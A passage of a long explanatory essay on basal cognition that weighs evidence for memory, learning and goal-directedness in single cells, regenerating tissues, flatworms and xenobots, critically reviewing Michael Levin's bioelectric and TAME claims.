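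Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind baseline. For a patch of brain with 10,000 neurons and a million connections, a random walk could pass through different connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of spikes, and each choice would give a different *K*. They answer that researchers who use *K* must state such choices openly and show how much they matter. This is an advantage over an informal judgement that a worm is clever, and it is why anyone can redo the flatworm calculation with 132 genes. However, the amoeba's baseline is a real cell wandering about, while the flatworm's is an imaginary search through sets of genes, so the amoeba's score of 2 and the flatworm's score of 21 are not comparable and do not show that the flatworm is more intelligent.

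They also consider the objection that organisms obviously do better than chance. They reply that *K* turns this truism into a quantity that researchers can compare and test, and that adding up the *K* of separate stages can show where the efficiency comes from. The addition works only if the advantages at each stage multiply, which they often don't. If two 100-step corridors lie end to end with a one-way door between them, the blind walker needs 20,000 steps and the directed one needs 200. Each corridor has a *K* of 2, and so does the whole route, although adding the two stages would give 4.

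*K* would be most reliable for comparing two systems in the same problem space, such as a normal amoeba and one whose cyclic AMP receptors do not work. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the blind baseline and leaves only the logarithm of how many times faster one cell is than the other, a ratio that a biologist could have measured without *K*.

Chis-Ciure and Levin don't claim that *K* by itself establishes cognition in the richer sense that sceptics such as the philosopher Fred Adams have in mind, though they ask what cognition is if not this. For agency in the thin sense, a high *K* shows that a system reaches a state much more efficiently than chance would. The observer chose that state, and the system could be reaching it through feedback, memory, an inherited reflex or a slope. Measuring *K* during a perturbation test would be more informative. For example, a marble stuck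 behind a ridge does worse than a blind walker, which eventually wanders around it.

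## Single cells that remember, choose and learn

The bacterium *E. coli* navigates by comparing concentrations of a chemical over time, because it is only about two micrometres long and would gain little by comparing them at its two ends. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria into a stronger solution of an attractant. The solution was uniform, so there was no gradient to follow, yet the cells stopped tumbling and swam smoothly for a while, as they do when conditions are improving. As Lyon and Cheng point out, this kind of navigation requires at least a short-term memory.

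### How a bacterium remembers the last few seconds

The memory consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors that detect the attractant. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, that attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, when active. CheY then drifts to the motors that turn the cell's flagella. CheY with phosphate makes the motors reverse, and the cell tumbles. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active. Another enzyme continually removes phosphate from CheY, so within a fraction of a second tumbles become rarer and the cell's current run gets longer.

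With this mechanism alone, a cell in a rich broth would almost stop tumbling and could not respond to further improvements. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, prevent that. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors and CheB removes them. Each methyl group makes CheA more active, which opposes the effect of the attractant. CheB works best when CheA has activated it, so when attractant inhibits CheA, CheB slows down too, methyl groups build up, and CheA returns to its original activity over several seconds. When the attractant becomes scarcer, CheA becomes more active, the cell tumbles more, and CheB removes methyl groups until CheA's activity falls back.

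The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the attractant concentration a few seconds ago, while the amount of attractant bound to the receptors reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on the difference. Experiments with brief pulses of attractant suggest that the cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it.

This mechanism has a set point that is easy to miss, a level of CheA activity, which determines how often the cell tumbles. The cell restores that activity to about the same level in a thin solution as in a rich one, and it climbs the gradient because the restoration takes time. Strictly speaking, *E. coli* regulates an enzyme, just as a thermostat regulates its sensor, and in the cell's usual surroundings that brings it to food. The cell has a memory, but it does not learn in the usual sense, because it responds to a given change in the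 same way however often the change occurs.

Bacteria also have longer memories. The News International's *Bacteria can remember without brain, new study finds* (2026) describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University and Georgia Tech in which *E. coli* from alternating feast and famine adapted to new food far faster than *E. coli* from a stable environment, even when their immediate conditions were identical. According to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*, such memories can last across generations. A dividing cell passes on its proteins as well as its DNA, so the bacteria might have inherited useful proteins left over from the last feast. Those proteins would still be a trace of the past that helps the cell, but a much simpler one than a record of how often food arrives.

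### Stentor's escape attempts

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell, just visible to the naked eye, that anchors itself to debris and draws in food with tiny beating hairs called cilia. In 1906 Jennings reported that when he repeatedly squirted carmine powder at it, it first bent away, then altered the beat of its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. In 1967 two psychologists, Reynierse and Walsh, reported that they could not reproduce this, and most specialists stopped believing it. But Reynierse and Walsh had failed to obtain *S. roeseli* and had instead used *Stentor coeruleus*, which readily swims away.

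Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) retested *S. roeseli* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*. Carmine rarely had any effect, so they used plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but the statistics showed a clear order. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or altered their cilia. In 44 cases a cell both contracted and gave one of these milder responses, and the milder response came first in 40 of them, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

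The final choice was more surprising, because after each contraction a cell had about a 50% chance of detaching, however many times it had already contracted. About 0.5*ᵏ* of the cells were therefore still attached after *k* contractions, or one in eight after three. This choice looks like a coin toss and needs no memory.

The sequence is closer to James's frog than anything *E. coli* does, because the cell changes its response when the irritation continues. But the cell may not be keeping track of what has failed. Dexter and colleagues could not tell whether the cells were reacting to each pulse or to azide building up over several pulses. If the dose was rising, and bending takes less irritation than contracting, the cells would bend before contracting even without any memory. A test with a constant dose would distinguish these possibilities. Sims (2023), in *The Principle of Dynamic Holism*,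 adds that *S. roeseli* does not encounter carmine or beads in azide in the wild, so it is hard to infer what the sequence is for.

### Three kinds of learning

Dexter and colleagues say that Stentor's sequence is neither habituation nor conditioning. Psychologists who study learning use those terms, and they distinguish three kinds of change that are easy to confuse in a single cell.

| Kind | What happens | What the experimenter must rule out | Evidence in single cells |
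|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens | Fatigue or injury, by showing that a different or stronger stimulus still works | Strong, from several species and laboratories |
| Sensitisation | A strong stimulus makes the cell respond more to other stimuli | A lasting change in the cell's surroundings | Fair, but with less detailed work than on habituation |
| Associative learning | The cell responds to one stimulus because it has predicted another | Sensitisation, by giving other cells the same stimuli unpaired | Disputed |

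The control for associative learning matters because sensitisation can look the same. A strong stimulus can make a cell respond afterwards to a weak one, whether or not the two occurred together. To show that a cell has connected two events, an experimenter has to show that their relative timing affected its later response.

### Habituation

*S. coeruleus*, the species that misled Reynierse and Walsh, is a good subject for studying habituation. It contracts when someone taps its dish, but becomes less likely to contract as the taps continue. This is useful, since a contracted cell cannot feed. A harder tap still makes it contract, so it is not just exhausted. The response recovers after a rest, but a second series of taps produces habituation faster than the first did, so some trace of the first series survived.

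The molecular basis is less clear. UCSF (2026), whose researchers have been investigating it, describes the machinery as similar to that of human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same work, reports that drugs that block protein production sped up habituation, the opposite of their effect in animals. Stentor may use many of the same parts as a neuron but combine them differently.

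The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* habituates over days. It is a single cell with many nuclei, and it can grow large enough to cover a dish. Boisseau and colleagues (2016) placed food beyond a bridge of jelly that contained quinine, a bitter repellent. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), the slime moulds at first showed clear aversion to the bridge, but this gradually faded over five days of crossings. The same happened with caffeine. Slime moulds habituated to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, so neither fatigue nor a general dulling of the senses can explain the result.

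Later experiments found that this memory can last longer. *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) reports that habituation to quinine or caffeine can last up to two days, and that habituation to salt survived a month in which the slime mould dried out and lay dormant. When a habituated slime mould fuses with an untrained one, the combined cell is habituated too. These results suggest that the memory is chemical and can spread through the cell's fluid. An obvious candidate is the repellent itself, which the cell may absorb as it crosses. That would still count as memory in the cybernetic sense, because the cell's past would change its behaviour in a specific and useful way. But it would be more like a person getting used to salty food than a person learning a fact.

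Human cells can also habituate, at least when engineered to respond to light. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells*, Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues (2020) gave human embryonic kidney cells a light-sensitive protein that changes the voltage across the membrane. The voltage changed less and less with repeated flashes, and the effect reversed when the flashes stopped. It also depended on how frequent and intense the flashes were, as habituation in animals does. However, some of the decline may come from the added protein itself becoming less responsive.

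### Spaced signals and simulated genes

Students who spread their revision over several days usually remember more than those who do it all at once. *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells* (Kukushkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for the same pattern in two lines of human cells growing in dishes. The researchers engineered the cells to make a glowing enzyme whenever CREB, a protein involved in forming memories in animals, switched on its target genes. They then used chemicals to set off the relevant signals. Four separate pulses produced a stronger and longer-lasting glow than one continuous pulse, and blocking either CREB or the signalling protein ERK removed the difference.

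The experiment shows that the spacing effect does not need a network of neurons. It is weaker evidence that a kidney cell learns, because the researchers measured a glow they had built into the cells, and the cells did not get better at anything as a result. The effect may also need very little machinery. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (Pla-Mauri and Solé, 2026) presents minimal gene circuits for the spacing effect, habituation and sensitisation.

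Researchers have also found conditioning in simulations of gene networks, in which genes and proteins turn one another up or down. In the standard test, one molecule raises a response molecule from the start, like the food that made Pavlov's dogs salivate. Another molecule, like his bell, has no effect on the response at first. The researcher stimulates both together for a while and then stimulates the bell molecule alone. In some networks, it now raises the response. The pairing has pushed these networks into a different stable pattern of activity without changing their equations.

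Pigozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks in this way and found that training also increased a measure of how far the network works as an integrated whole, beyond what its parts do separately. This is relevant to how parts become a larger agent. Because the networks were models, though, the result shows only that known kinds of gene network could support conditioning, not that living cells use them for it. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognition spaces* that small molecular networks can have a memory even outside a cell. If so, memory alone is not a sign of much agency.

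### The dispute over Paramecium

The oldest serious evidence for associative learning in a living cell comes from Beatrice Gelber, an American psychologist who began training *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, while a graduate student. In her 1952 experiments she lowered a wire into a dish of paramecia for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third trial she coated it with bacteria, which they eat. Afterwards more of them clung to the wire, even when it was clean. This did not happen in an untrained group or in a group exposed only to clean wires. Gelber later found that the effect was still present three hours after widely spaced training but not after closely spaced training, and that it could last up to 12 hours.

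The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the wire left bacteria in the dish, so the paramecia might have been gathering around food. Katz and Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before the final test. Most later reviewers dismissed her work.

In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) think that the critics' objections were accepted too readily. They point out that Gelber had routinely stirred the dish between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she did. They also suggest another explanation for the stirring result. Stirring spread the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted food, and animals stop responding to a signal if food becomes just as common without it. They conclude that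 Gelber did demonstrate conditioning.

Their points about Jensen's methods are good, but their argument about stirring is less convincing. It requires the paramecia to have unlearned the connection in the short time between the stirring and the test, and they accept that plenty of bacteria were still in the dish. Brette (2021), in *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*, points out a further problem. Gelber had found no response when she tested trained paramecia in the dark, which suggested that they were reacting to the sight of the wire, perhaps its shadow. But Katz and Deterline obtained the effect when they ran the whole experiment in the dark. Moving trained paramecia into fresh fluid before the test would avoid the problem of leftover bacteria.

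A later study, *Classical conditioning in paramecia* (Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid, 1979), did not use food. Single paramecia in glass tubes received a four-second vibration, with an electric shock during the last two seconds. The shock makes a paramecium jerk backwards and spin. Over ten trials, paramecia that received the pairing increasingly did this before the shock came, while those that received the same vibrations and shocks at separate times did not. In another experiment, 15 paramecia received the pairing and 15 received vibrations and shocks at random times, which sometimes coincided. The paired group responded to the vibration far more often. This comparison properly controls for sensitisation, and because both groups received shocks, a change in the fluid is unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence for memory after 24 hours is weaker, because the main comparison had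 only five paramecia in each group.

Hennessey and colleagues' design is the best of the older ones, but the result still needs independent replication, and the field's record on that is poor. Dexter and colleagues, who are open to the idea of sophisticated behaviour in single cells, write that claims of associative learning in ciliates repeatedly failed to replicate. Some apparent successes also had simpler explanations. Paramecia in a vertical tube got faster at escaping from the bottom, which looked like learning, but Hinkle and Wood (1994) found that Stentor swam downwards more often even when the exit was at the top. Loy and colleagues (2021), who reviewed associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms, were also sceptical about the single cells.

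Newer reports have reopened the question without settling it. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) extended the claim to another kind of cell. In 2026 Gershman's group reported associative learning in *S. coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the cells received a pair of taps every 45 seconds, a weak one followed one second later by a strong one. Over the first ten or so pairs they became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and then the response gradually faded. Conditioning would produce the rise, and the fall looks like habituation. But strong taps alone might make a cell more responsive, so the evidence for associative learning depends on how much larger the rise is than in cells that receive the same taps unpaired. The study also used a different species and different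 stimuli from Gelber's, so it does not replicate her work, and it comes from a group already sympathetic to her conclusion.

### Parts that already have goals

The dispute matters to Levin's view because he requires a Self to connect different kinds of events, as the rat in his example does when it associates touching a lever with getting food. A cell that only habituates does not clearly do anything similar, since it has only one kind of event to track. A paramecium that associated a vibration with a shock would meet the requirement. So if the sceptics are right about associative learning, single cells may still have goals without being Selves in Levin's sense.

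Having goals requires much less than learning does. *E. coli* corrects its own errors with a feedback loop that biochemists understand almost molecule by molecule, and it would have goals even if it couldn't learn. This firmly supports the scale-free view at the level of single cells. Cells were finding food and avoiding harm for over a billion years before any of them formed animals, so they already had goals when they combined. A tissue could therefore redirect what its cells already do instead of having to create goal-directedness from nothing.

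However, the evidence is better for cells that live alone than for cells in a body. In the IAI TV interview *Michael Levin: Memory and intelligence do not require a brain*, Levin says that his group has found memory and the capacity to learn in both cells and tissues. Yet the kidney cells that habituated had an added light sensor, and Kukushkin's cells had an added reporter. Gershman and colleagues note that a cell in a body faces different demands from one that must fend for itself, and they regard the role of learning inside the organism as an open question. A liver cell's neighbours and the blood, for example, supply much of what a paramecium must find for itself.

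## How tissues reach a target anatomy

Levin extends his claim about flatworm fragments to other tissues, which he thinks can pursue goals that none of their cells has, such as a particular arrangement of eyes, nostrils and jaws. The evidence for this has to come from cases where something went wrong and the tissue corrected it. Reliable development is not enough, because an assembly line with no inspectors also produces good cars until something goes wrong.

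### Faces, limbs and kidney tubules

In 2012 Vandenberg, Adams and Levin interfered with a proton pump in embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which produced tadpoles with misshapen faces. They measured the positions of facial landmarks as the tadpoles grew. Over the first few months, the jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, moved toward their normal shapes and places, often in directions they don't take in a normal tadpole. The unusual directions matter because if each organ had made only its usual movements, a jaw that started in the wrong place would have ended in the wrong place.

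Another laboratory at Tufts has since found a limit to this ability. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues caused facial defects in four ways. After treatment with thioridazine, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, more than 60% of the tadpoles had severely malformed cartilage when they began to feed, but only 13% did a few stages later. Their nostrils went from more than 10 degrees out of line to less than 3. After a genetic treatment that hinders cartilage formation, the share with noticeable malformations fell from about 80% to 43%. But after treatment with the drug ICI 118,551, 90 to 98% of tadpoles had severe defects at every stage. Some of their cartilage seemed to be missing, so Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape a part but cannot make a new one.

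Some tadpoles with two misshapen eyes corrected one but not the other. This suggests that at least some of the correction is local, and that the tissue is not comparing the whole face with a single template.

Missing parts do not explain every failure to reach the target anatomy. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared defects caused by thioridazine with those caused by ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. Most of the thioridazine defects improved, but the ivermectin defects persisted or got worse, even in muscles and cartilages that the thioridazine group repaired. The ivermectin group's eyes had normal proportions at the first measurement but abnormal ones at the second, long after the researchers had washed out the drug. The study is small, with 24 to 30 animals in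 each group for the cartilage measurements, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment. Still, it counts against the idea that a tadpole's face develops toward the same target from any starting point.

Ivermectin alters the voltage of cells, so it may have changed the target itself. That explanation could be used to explain any failure unless it leads to a new prediction, which here is that the ivermectin faces will settle on a consistent abnormal shape and return to it when disturbed. Jones and colleagues suspect the nerves instead, because the ivermectin tadpoles had too few in the face and the thioridazine tadpoles had too many.

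Levin also cites older experiments in which a salamander's tail, grafted onto its flank, slowly remodelled into something like a limb, which is what belongs there. He interprets this as the body restoring its large-scale plan. But in 1925 the embryologist Boris Balinsky found that the flank of a newt embryo can grow an extra limb in response to quite different grafts, including a transplanted ear rudiment. The tail may therefore have remodelled because neighbouring tissue sent it ordinary limb-forming signals, without any part of the animal comparing the result with a plan.

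The kidney example comes from newts with extra sets of chromosomes, which make their cells much larger. A normal kidney tubule is about ten cells around. As the cells get bigger, fewer of them form the ring, until in the most extreme case a single cell bends round on itself, but the tubule's diameter stays the same. Ordinary cells have to signal to one another to form the ring, whereas the giant cell has to bend its internal skeleton. This is a good match for James's criterion of reaching the same end by different means. It is less clear that the tissue measures the diameter. A chemical signal that spreads a fixed distance before it fades, for instance, could mark out a tube of the same width whatever the size of the cells.

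### How voltage can steer genes

Levin thinks cells coordinate these corrections largely through electricity. Pumps in a cell's membrane move sodium out and potassium in. Ion channels, protein pores that admit particular ions, let some of the potassium leak back out. Because potassium ions are positive, their loss leaves the inside of the cell negative relative to the outside. This voltage across the membrane is called the resting voltage, and it is usually between about −10 and −90 millivolts. All cells have one, not only nerve and muscle cells.

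Neighbouring cells can share their voltages through gap junctions, so a tissue has a pattern of more and less negative regions. In *Bioelectrical signaling has rich history*, a letter to the editor in Physics Today, Levin says that this spatial pattern carries the signal. The pattern can also outlast its cause. *Bioelectric networks* points out that many channels and gap junctions respond to voltage, so a change in voltage can open or close the channels that sustain it.

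Voltage affects genes only through intermediate steps. Depolarisation, which makes the inside of the cell less negative, can open channels that admit calcium, and calcium activates enzymes that turn genes on or off. Voltage can also drive charged molecules such as serotonin from one cell to the next. Whited and Levin (2019), in *Bioelectrical controls of morphogenesis*, review how voltage changes affect protein signalling pathways and gene networks.

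In 2012 Pai and colleagues, in Levin's laboratory, showed that voltage can start the development of an eye. They changed the voltage of cells in early frog embryos by giving them extra ion channels, and some of the tadpoles grew well-formed eyes far outside the head. The effect depended on calcium channels. The researchers had supplied no instructions for making a lens or a retina. The voltage needed to contain little information because the cells' genes already held the rest.

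### Worms with two heads

In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control which end of a regenerating flatworm fragment became the head, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*.

In 2010 Oviedo and colleagues found that briefly blocking gap junctions could permanently change the anatomy that a planarian regenerates. They cut pieces from *Dugesia japonica* and blocked the junctions with octanol, and some of the pieces grew a head at both ends. When the researchers later cut off both heads in plain water, the middle piece grew two heads again. It did the same after further rounds of cutting, long after the octanol had left the tissue. A later study, *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (2019), describes a typical treatment as three days in a weak octanol solution, and counts a worm as two-headed if it has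 at least one eye at each end.

Blocking gap junctions changes voltage indirectly, but more direct methods also work. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes experiments by Beane and colleagues with ivermectin, which opens chloride channels. In water with enough chloride to depolarise the cells, ivermectin produced two-headed worms. A drug that made the cells more negative produced worms with no head. Because shifting the voltage in either direction affected head formation, the extra heads are unlikely to be just a side effect of octanol.

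Durant and colleagues reported in 2017 that about a quarter of worm fragments treated with octanol grew two heads, while most of the others became worms that looked normal. But when the researchers cut these normal-looking worms in plain water, about a quarter of the new fragments also grew two heads. Although the worms had normal anatomy, their voltage pattern was abnormal, with depolarised tissue at both ends.

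Levin reads this as a stored set point, like a thermostat's. A room can be at 20 degrees while its thermostat is set to 25, and you can't tell the setting from the room's temperature until the heating comes on. Similarly, he argues, the worm has one head while its voltage pattern specifies two, and the mismatch has no effect until somebody cuts the worm. The set point is rewritable, since a few days of a drug changed it without altering the DNA sequence. Levin adds that some planarians have different numbers of chromosomes in different cells, yet regenerate the correct anatomy almost every time. His other example of such a memory is the deer's antler. If a stag injures a branch one year, an extra point can grow at the same place in later years, even though the injured antler has fallen off.

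The worms that look normal are the best evidence for this reading, because their present anatomy differs from the anatomy they will regenerate. The worms with two visible heads are much weaker evidence, because their regeneration can be explained without a stored number of heads. A fragment of an ordinary worm regrows a head on the side where its head used to be. Both cut ends of a two-headed worm's middle piece face a place where a head used to be, so the same rule produces two heads.

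Even the normal-looking worms do not fit the thermostat comparison very well. If their tissue had stored the target "two heads", nearly all of their fragments should have grown two heads, but only a quarter did. It looks more as if the drug made the outcome of each new cut random, with unequal odds of one head or two. The treatment still had a lasting effect, but that effect is the loss of a preference for one head, and not obviously a new preference for two.

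*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes a contrasting experiment in which researchers cut off the heads of a different planarian, *Girardia dorotocephala*, and briefly exposed the worms to octanol. Some grew heads shaped like those of other species, with matching changes in the brain. Within several weeks, however, the heads remodelled into the shape normal for *G. dorotocephala*. The tissue returned to its target anatomy without further injury, so in this case the drug had not rewritten the target.

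### Bodies without a history

One possible explanation for all of these targets is natural selection, which favoured ancestors of frogs and worms that could repair themselves. Xenobots and anthrobots are a test of this explanation because they are moving groups of cells whose form no ancestor had.

Kriegman and colleagues described the first xenobots in 2020. A computer program searched for shapes that would move, and the researchers carved those shapes out of frog skin and heart tissue. In 2021 Blackiston and colleagues described making xenobots by taking a piece of an early frog embryo that would normally have become skin and letting it heal into a ball on its own. Within a few days the ball grew cilia and began to swim. On a tadpole, cilia like these move mucus over the skin. When the researchers cut deeply into the xenobots, most of the wound closed within minutes. Later in 2021 Kriegman's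 team reported that swimming xenobots pushed loose cells into piles, and that some of the piles developed into new swimmers.

Anthrobots grow from adult human airway cells without any change to their genes. Gumuskaya and colleagues reported in 2023 that single cells grew into balls in a gel, and that a change of surroundings then made their cilia face outward. The balls ranged from 30 to 500 micrometres across, and some swam in straight lines and others in circles. When clumps of them settled across a scratch in a layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back beneath them within three days.

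In 2025 Pai and colleagues compared unsculpted xenobots with frog embryos of the same age and found at least 537 gene transcripts that were more abundant in the xenobots. The xenobots also varied more from one another than the embryos did. Some of the transcripts are involved in detecting sound, so the researchers played sounds to the xenobots, and their movement changed. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* lists a 2025 study by Fotowat and colleagues of moving constructs whose neurons organise themselves into networks, and a 2026 study by Pai, Traer and colleagues of the mechanisms of memory in a synthetic living construct.

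These results show that cells can form a coherent moving body that selection never favoured. Showing that the body has a goal is harder. Almost any ball of tissue with beating cilia on the outside will move, and one that collects loose cells may just be sweeping up whatever is in its way. Wound closure is better evidence of a goal, since the tissue restores an earlier state, but skin cells in a frog also close wounds, and selection certainly favoured that. Memory that belonged to the whole body would be stronger evidence, but single cells such as *Stentor* can habituate, so an experimenter would have to show that the body remembers something its separate cells do not.

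If a xenobot passed such a test, it would have a goal in the cybernetic sense that no selection for xenobots could explain. This would refute the idea that every goal of a living whole exists because selection favoured it in that kind of whole. The goal could still depend partly on selection, which shaped the cilia, the adhesion between cells and the genes that respond to injury. Some philosophers define a thing's purpose by what its ancestors were selected to do. On their definition, a xenobot's swimming has no purpose, however flexible it is. Their disagreement with people who use the cybernetic sense is about definitions, so no experiment on xenobots could settle it.

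Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) quotes a conversation in which Levin suggests, more broadly, that evolution finds simple machines that receive "free gifts" from physics, computation and geometry. If only one kind of triangle is fit, for example, evolution has to find only two of its angles, because the three must add up to 180 degrees. This is true, and it helps explain why untested bodies can work at all. But a triangle does nothing to restore its third angle, so the example doesn't show that geometry can supply goals as well as forms.

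### Attractors and the role of bioelectricity

Many developmental biologists would describe all of these experiments without mentioning goals. In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or set of states, toward which a system moves from a range of starting points. Since the 1960s, theorists such as Stuart Kauffman have treated cell types as attractors of gene networks. In this view, a normal face is an attractor of the interactions among genes, chemical signals and mechanical forces in the tadpole's head. A tadpole whose face starts close enough to this state will develop a normal face, but one that ivermectin has pushed too far away will not. Similarly, the one-headed and two-headed forms are two stable states of the same flatworm.

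In a two-headed worm, the memory could lie in the nerves and a gradient of Wnt signalling, with voltage needed only to set them up. Wnt is a well-studied signalling pathway whose activity is high near a planarian's tail and low near its head. In 2008 several laboratories found that switching off one gene in this pathway, β-catenin, makes a head grow where a tail should be. Nerves may matter as well. The 2019 study of the planarian body axis, from Levin's own laboratory, found that the direction of the nerve fibres in a fragment controls which end becomes the head, and its model correctly predicted the results of several new kinds of cut.

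The best-known criticism of Levin's emphasis is a 2024 blog post, "Why TAME is lame", by the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger. According to Footnotes2Plato, Jaeger's main scientific objection is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and, even more, in evolution. According to a forum discussion, *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, Jaeger also argues that TAME is vacuous because it relabels ordinary physical control loops as intelligence. Jaeger still thinks that living things have agency. In a podcast interview for The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, he grounds it in the way organisms continuously regenerate themselves.

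Levin concedes part of this in his published answers. According to his laboratory's page at Tufts University, bioelectricity works alongside chemical and mechanical events but is special because cells use it to make decisions as a group. In 2019 he also accepted that one can model a goal-directed system as a system with attractors. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, likewise start from the fact that molecular events carry out everything the tissue does. For Levin, then, a face could be an attractor and still be a goal, and he would judge the two descriptions by which one helps somebody repair a face.

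Some evidence supports his view that voltage comes early. Durant and colleagues reported in 2019 that depolarising a flatworm fragment during only the first three hours after a cut changed its gene activity by six hours and led to two heads. The earliest known genetic differences between the fragment's two wounds appear at about six hours, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that voltage is merely a by-product of gene activity. But they also described the later stage as a pair of gene states that repress each other, which is a standard way to build a switch with two attractors. Early voltage could therefore trigger the outcome while the gene circuit stores it.

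Levin could be right even if the face is an attractor. A room with a thermostat also has an attractor, which is the temperature set on the dial. The dispute about flatworms is largely about whether they have anything like the dial and whether it is electrical.

Researchers could give two-headed worms the voltage pattern of a normal worm weeks after the octanol has gone, without cutting them or altering their Wnt activity or nerves. They would then remove the treatment, wait several days and cut the worms in plain water. If the voltage pattern is the stored set point, the normal pattern should persist and the fragments should grow one head. If the genes or nerves hold the memory, they should restore the two-headed voltage pattern, and the fragments should grow two heads. In a matching group, the researchers would alter Wnt activity or nerves while holding the voltage pattern fixed.

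It is difficult to change one of these things without changing the others. Biologists can add new ion channels to frogs but have had no way to do this in planarians, so they have relied on drugs and on silencing the worm's own genes, both of which can have wide effects. Frogs may therefore be better to start with, even though their target anatomies are less dramatic than a second head.

A further test would be to impose a pattern that planarians do not already have available, such as a head halfway along the side, and see whether the worm rebuilds it after injury. A tissue with an adjustable set point should accept a range of new targets, while one with only a few fixed attractors should fall back into one of them. So far, flatworms' responses to changes in voltage (one head, two heads, no head, or briefly the head of a related species) seem to fit a few fixed attractors better than an adjustable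 set point.

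## How cells join into a larger agent, and how the bond breaks

A flatworm can reach its target anatomy only if something binds many thousands of cells together, whether that anatomy is encoded in the worm's voltages or its genes. Levin and his collaborators have proposed several ways this binding could work. The best known depends on gap junctions, the channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells.

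### Signals with no sender

Cells often communicate by releasing molecules that attach to receptors on the surface of other cells. Because the molecule stays outside, the receiving cell can respond to it as something external, or not respond at all. A gap junction instead connects the insides of two cells directly. If an injury causes a burst of calcium in one cell, the burst can spread through the junction to its neighbour. Levin points out that the calcium carries no "metadata" about where it came from, so the neighbour reacts as if it had been injured too. He calls this a false memory for the neighbour but a true memory for the pair, since part of the pair was injured.

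As such traces mix, the cells' histories become harder to separate. Levin adds that if junctions strengthen with activity, a tissue could connect an action in one region with a reward in another, as a rat does when it learns to press a lever.

The contrast with ordinary signals is less sharp than this suggests. Many cells have receptors for molecules they also release, and those receptors respond the same way whichever cell the molecule came from. A trace in two cells is also not automatically one memory, because information can spread through a group without making the group a single agent. Better evidence of a shared memory would be a tissue that responded to a combination of two events when no single cell had registered both.

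Frog tadpoles provide some evidence of joint decisions. When experimenters depolarise certain cells, the animal's pigment cells may start to behave like melanoma, a skin cancer. *Bioelectric networks* reports that the outcome varies between tadpoles, but that in any one tadpole either all the pigment cells convert or none do. Blackiston and colleagues found in 2011 that conversion depends on serotonin, which can travel outside cells as well as through gap junctions. The cells clearly act as a unit, but they may not coordinate through gap junctions.

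Levin also argues that coupled cells cannot cheat one another, because any harm a cell does to its neighbour immediately affects the cell itself. In game theory terms, merging removes the option to defect. This is plausible for voltage and the small molecules that gap junctions carry, but less so for reproduction, since a cell that divides too often leaves more descendants even if it shares its calcium with its neighbours. In 2019 Levin also warned that too much sharing would produce a "homogenous soup" without distinct parts, so a body needs junctions that open and close selectively.

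### When one cell's error spreads

Levin uses "stress" to mean the distance between a system's present state and its set point. A cell in the wrong place in an embryo has to move, but its neighbours are already in the right places, so they have no stress to reduce and stay where they are. If the misplaced cell's stress molecules leak into them, they become stressed too and start to move about, which lets it through. Stress then falls in all the cells. The neighbours have helped without altruism, because each cell was only reducing its own stress.

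In *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, Shreesha and Levin (2024) tested this idea on simulated embryos. Each embryo was a grid of black and white cells that had to form a smiling face. In one population the cells could move and share stress, in another they could move but not share it, and in a third, "hardwired" population they could not move at all. In every generation the program kept the 10% of embryos that came closest to the face and refilled the population with mutated copies of their starting patterns. The researchers ran each experiment ten times, for 1,000 generations each time.

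On a 30 by 30 grid of cells, the population that shared stress formed a perfect face by about generation 400. By generation 1,000, the hardwired population scored 0.975 out of 1, and the population that moved without sharing stress scored 0.91. On a 20 by 20 grid, sharing produced a perfect face in about 100 generations. On a 50 by 50 grid, no population formed a perfect face, and sharing did no better than hardwiring. Sharing also let a moving cell affect more distant cells at the start of development, up to 30 units away compared with 5 without sharing.

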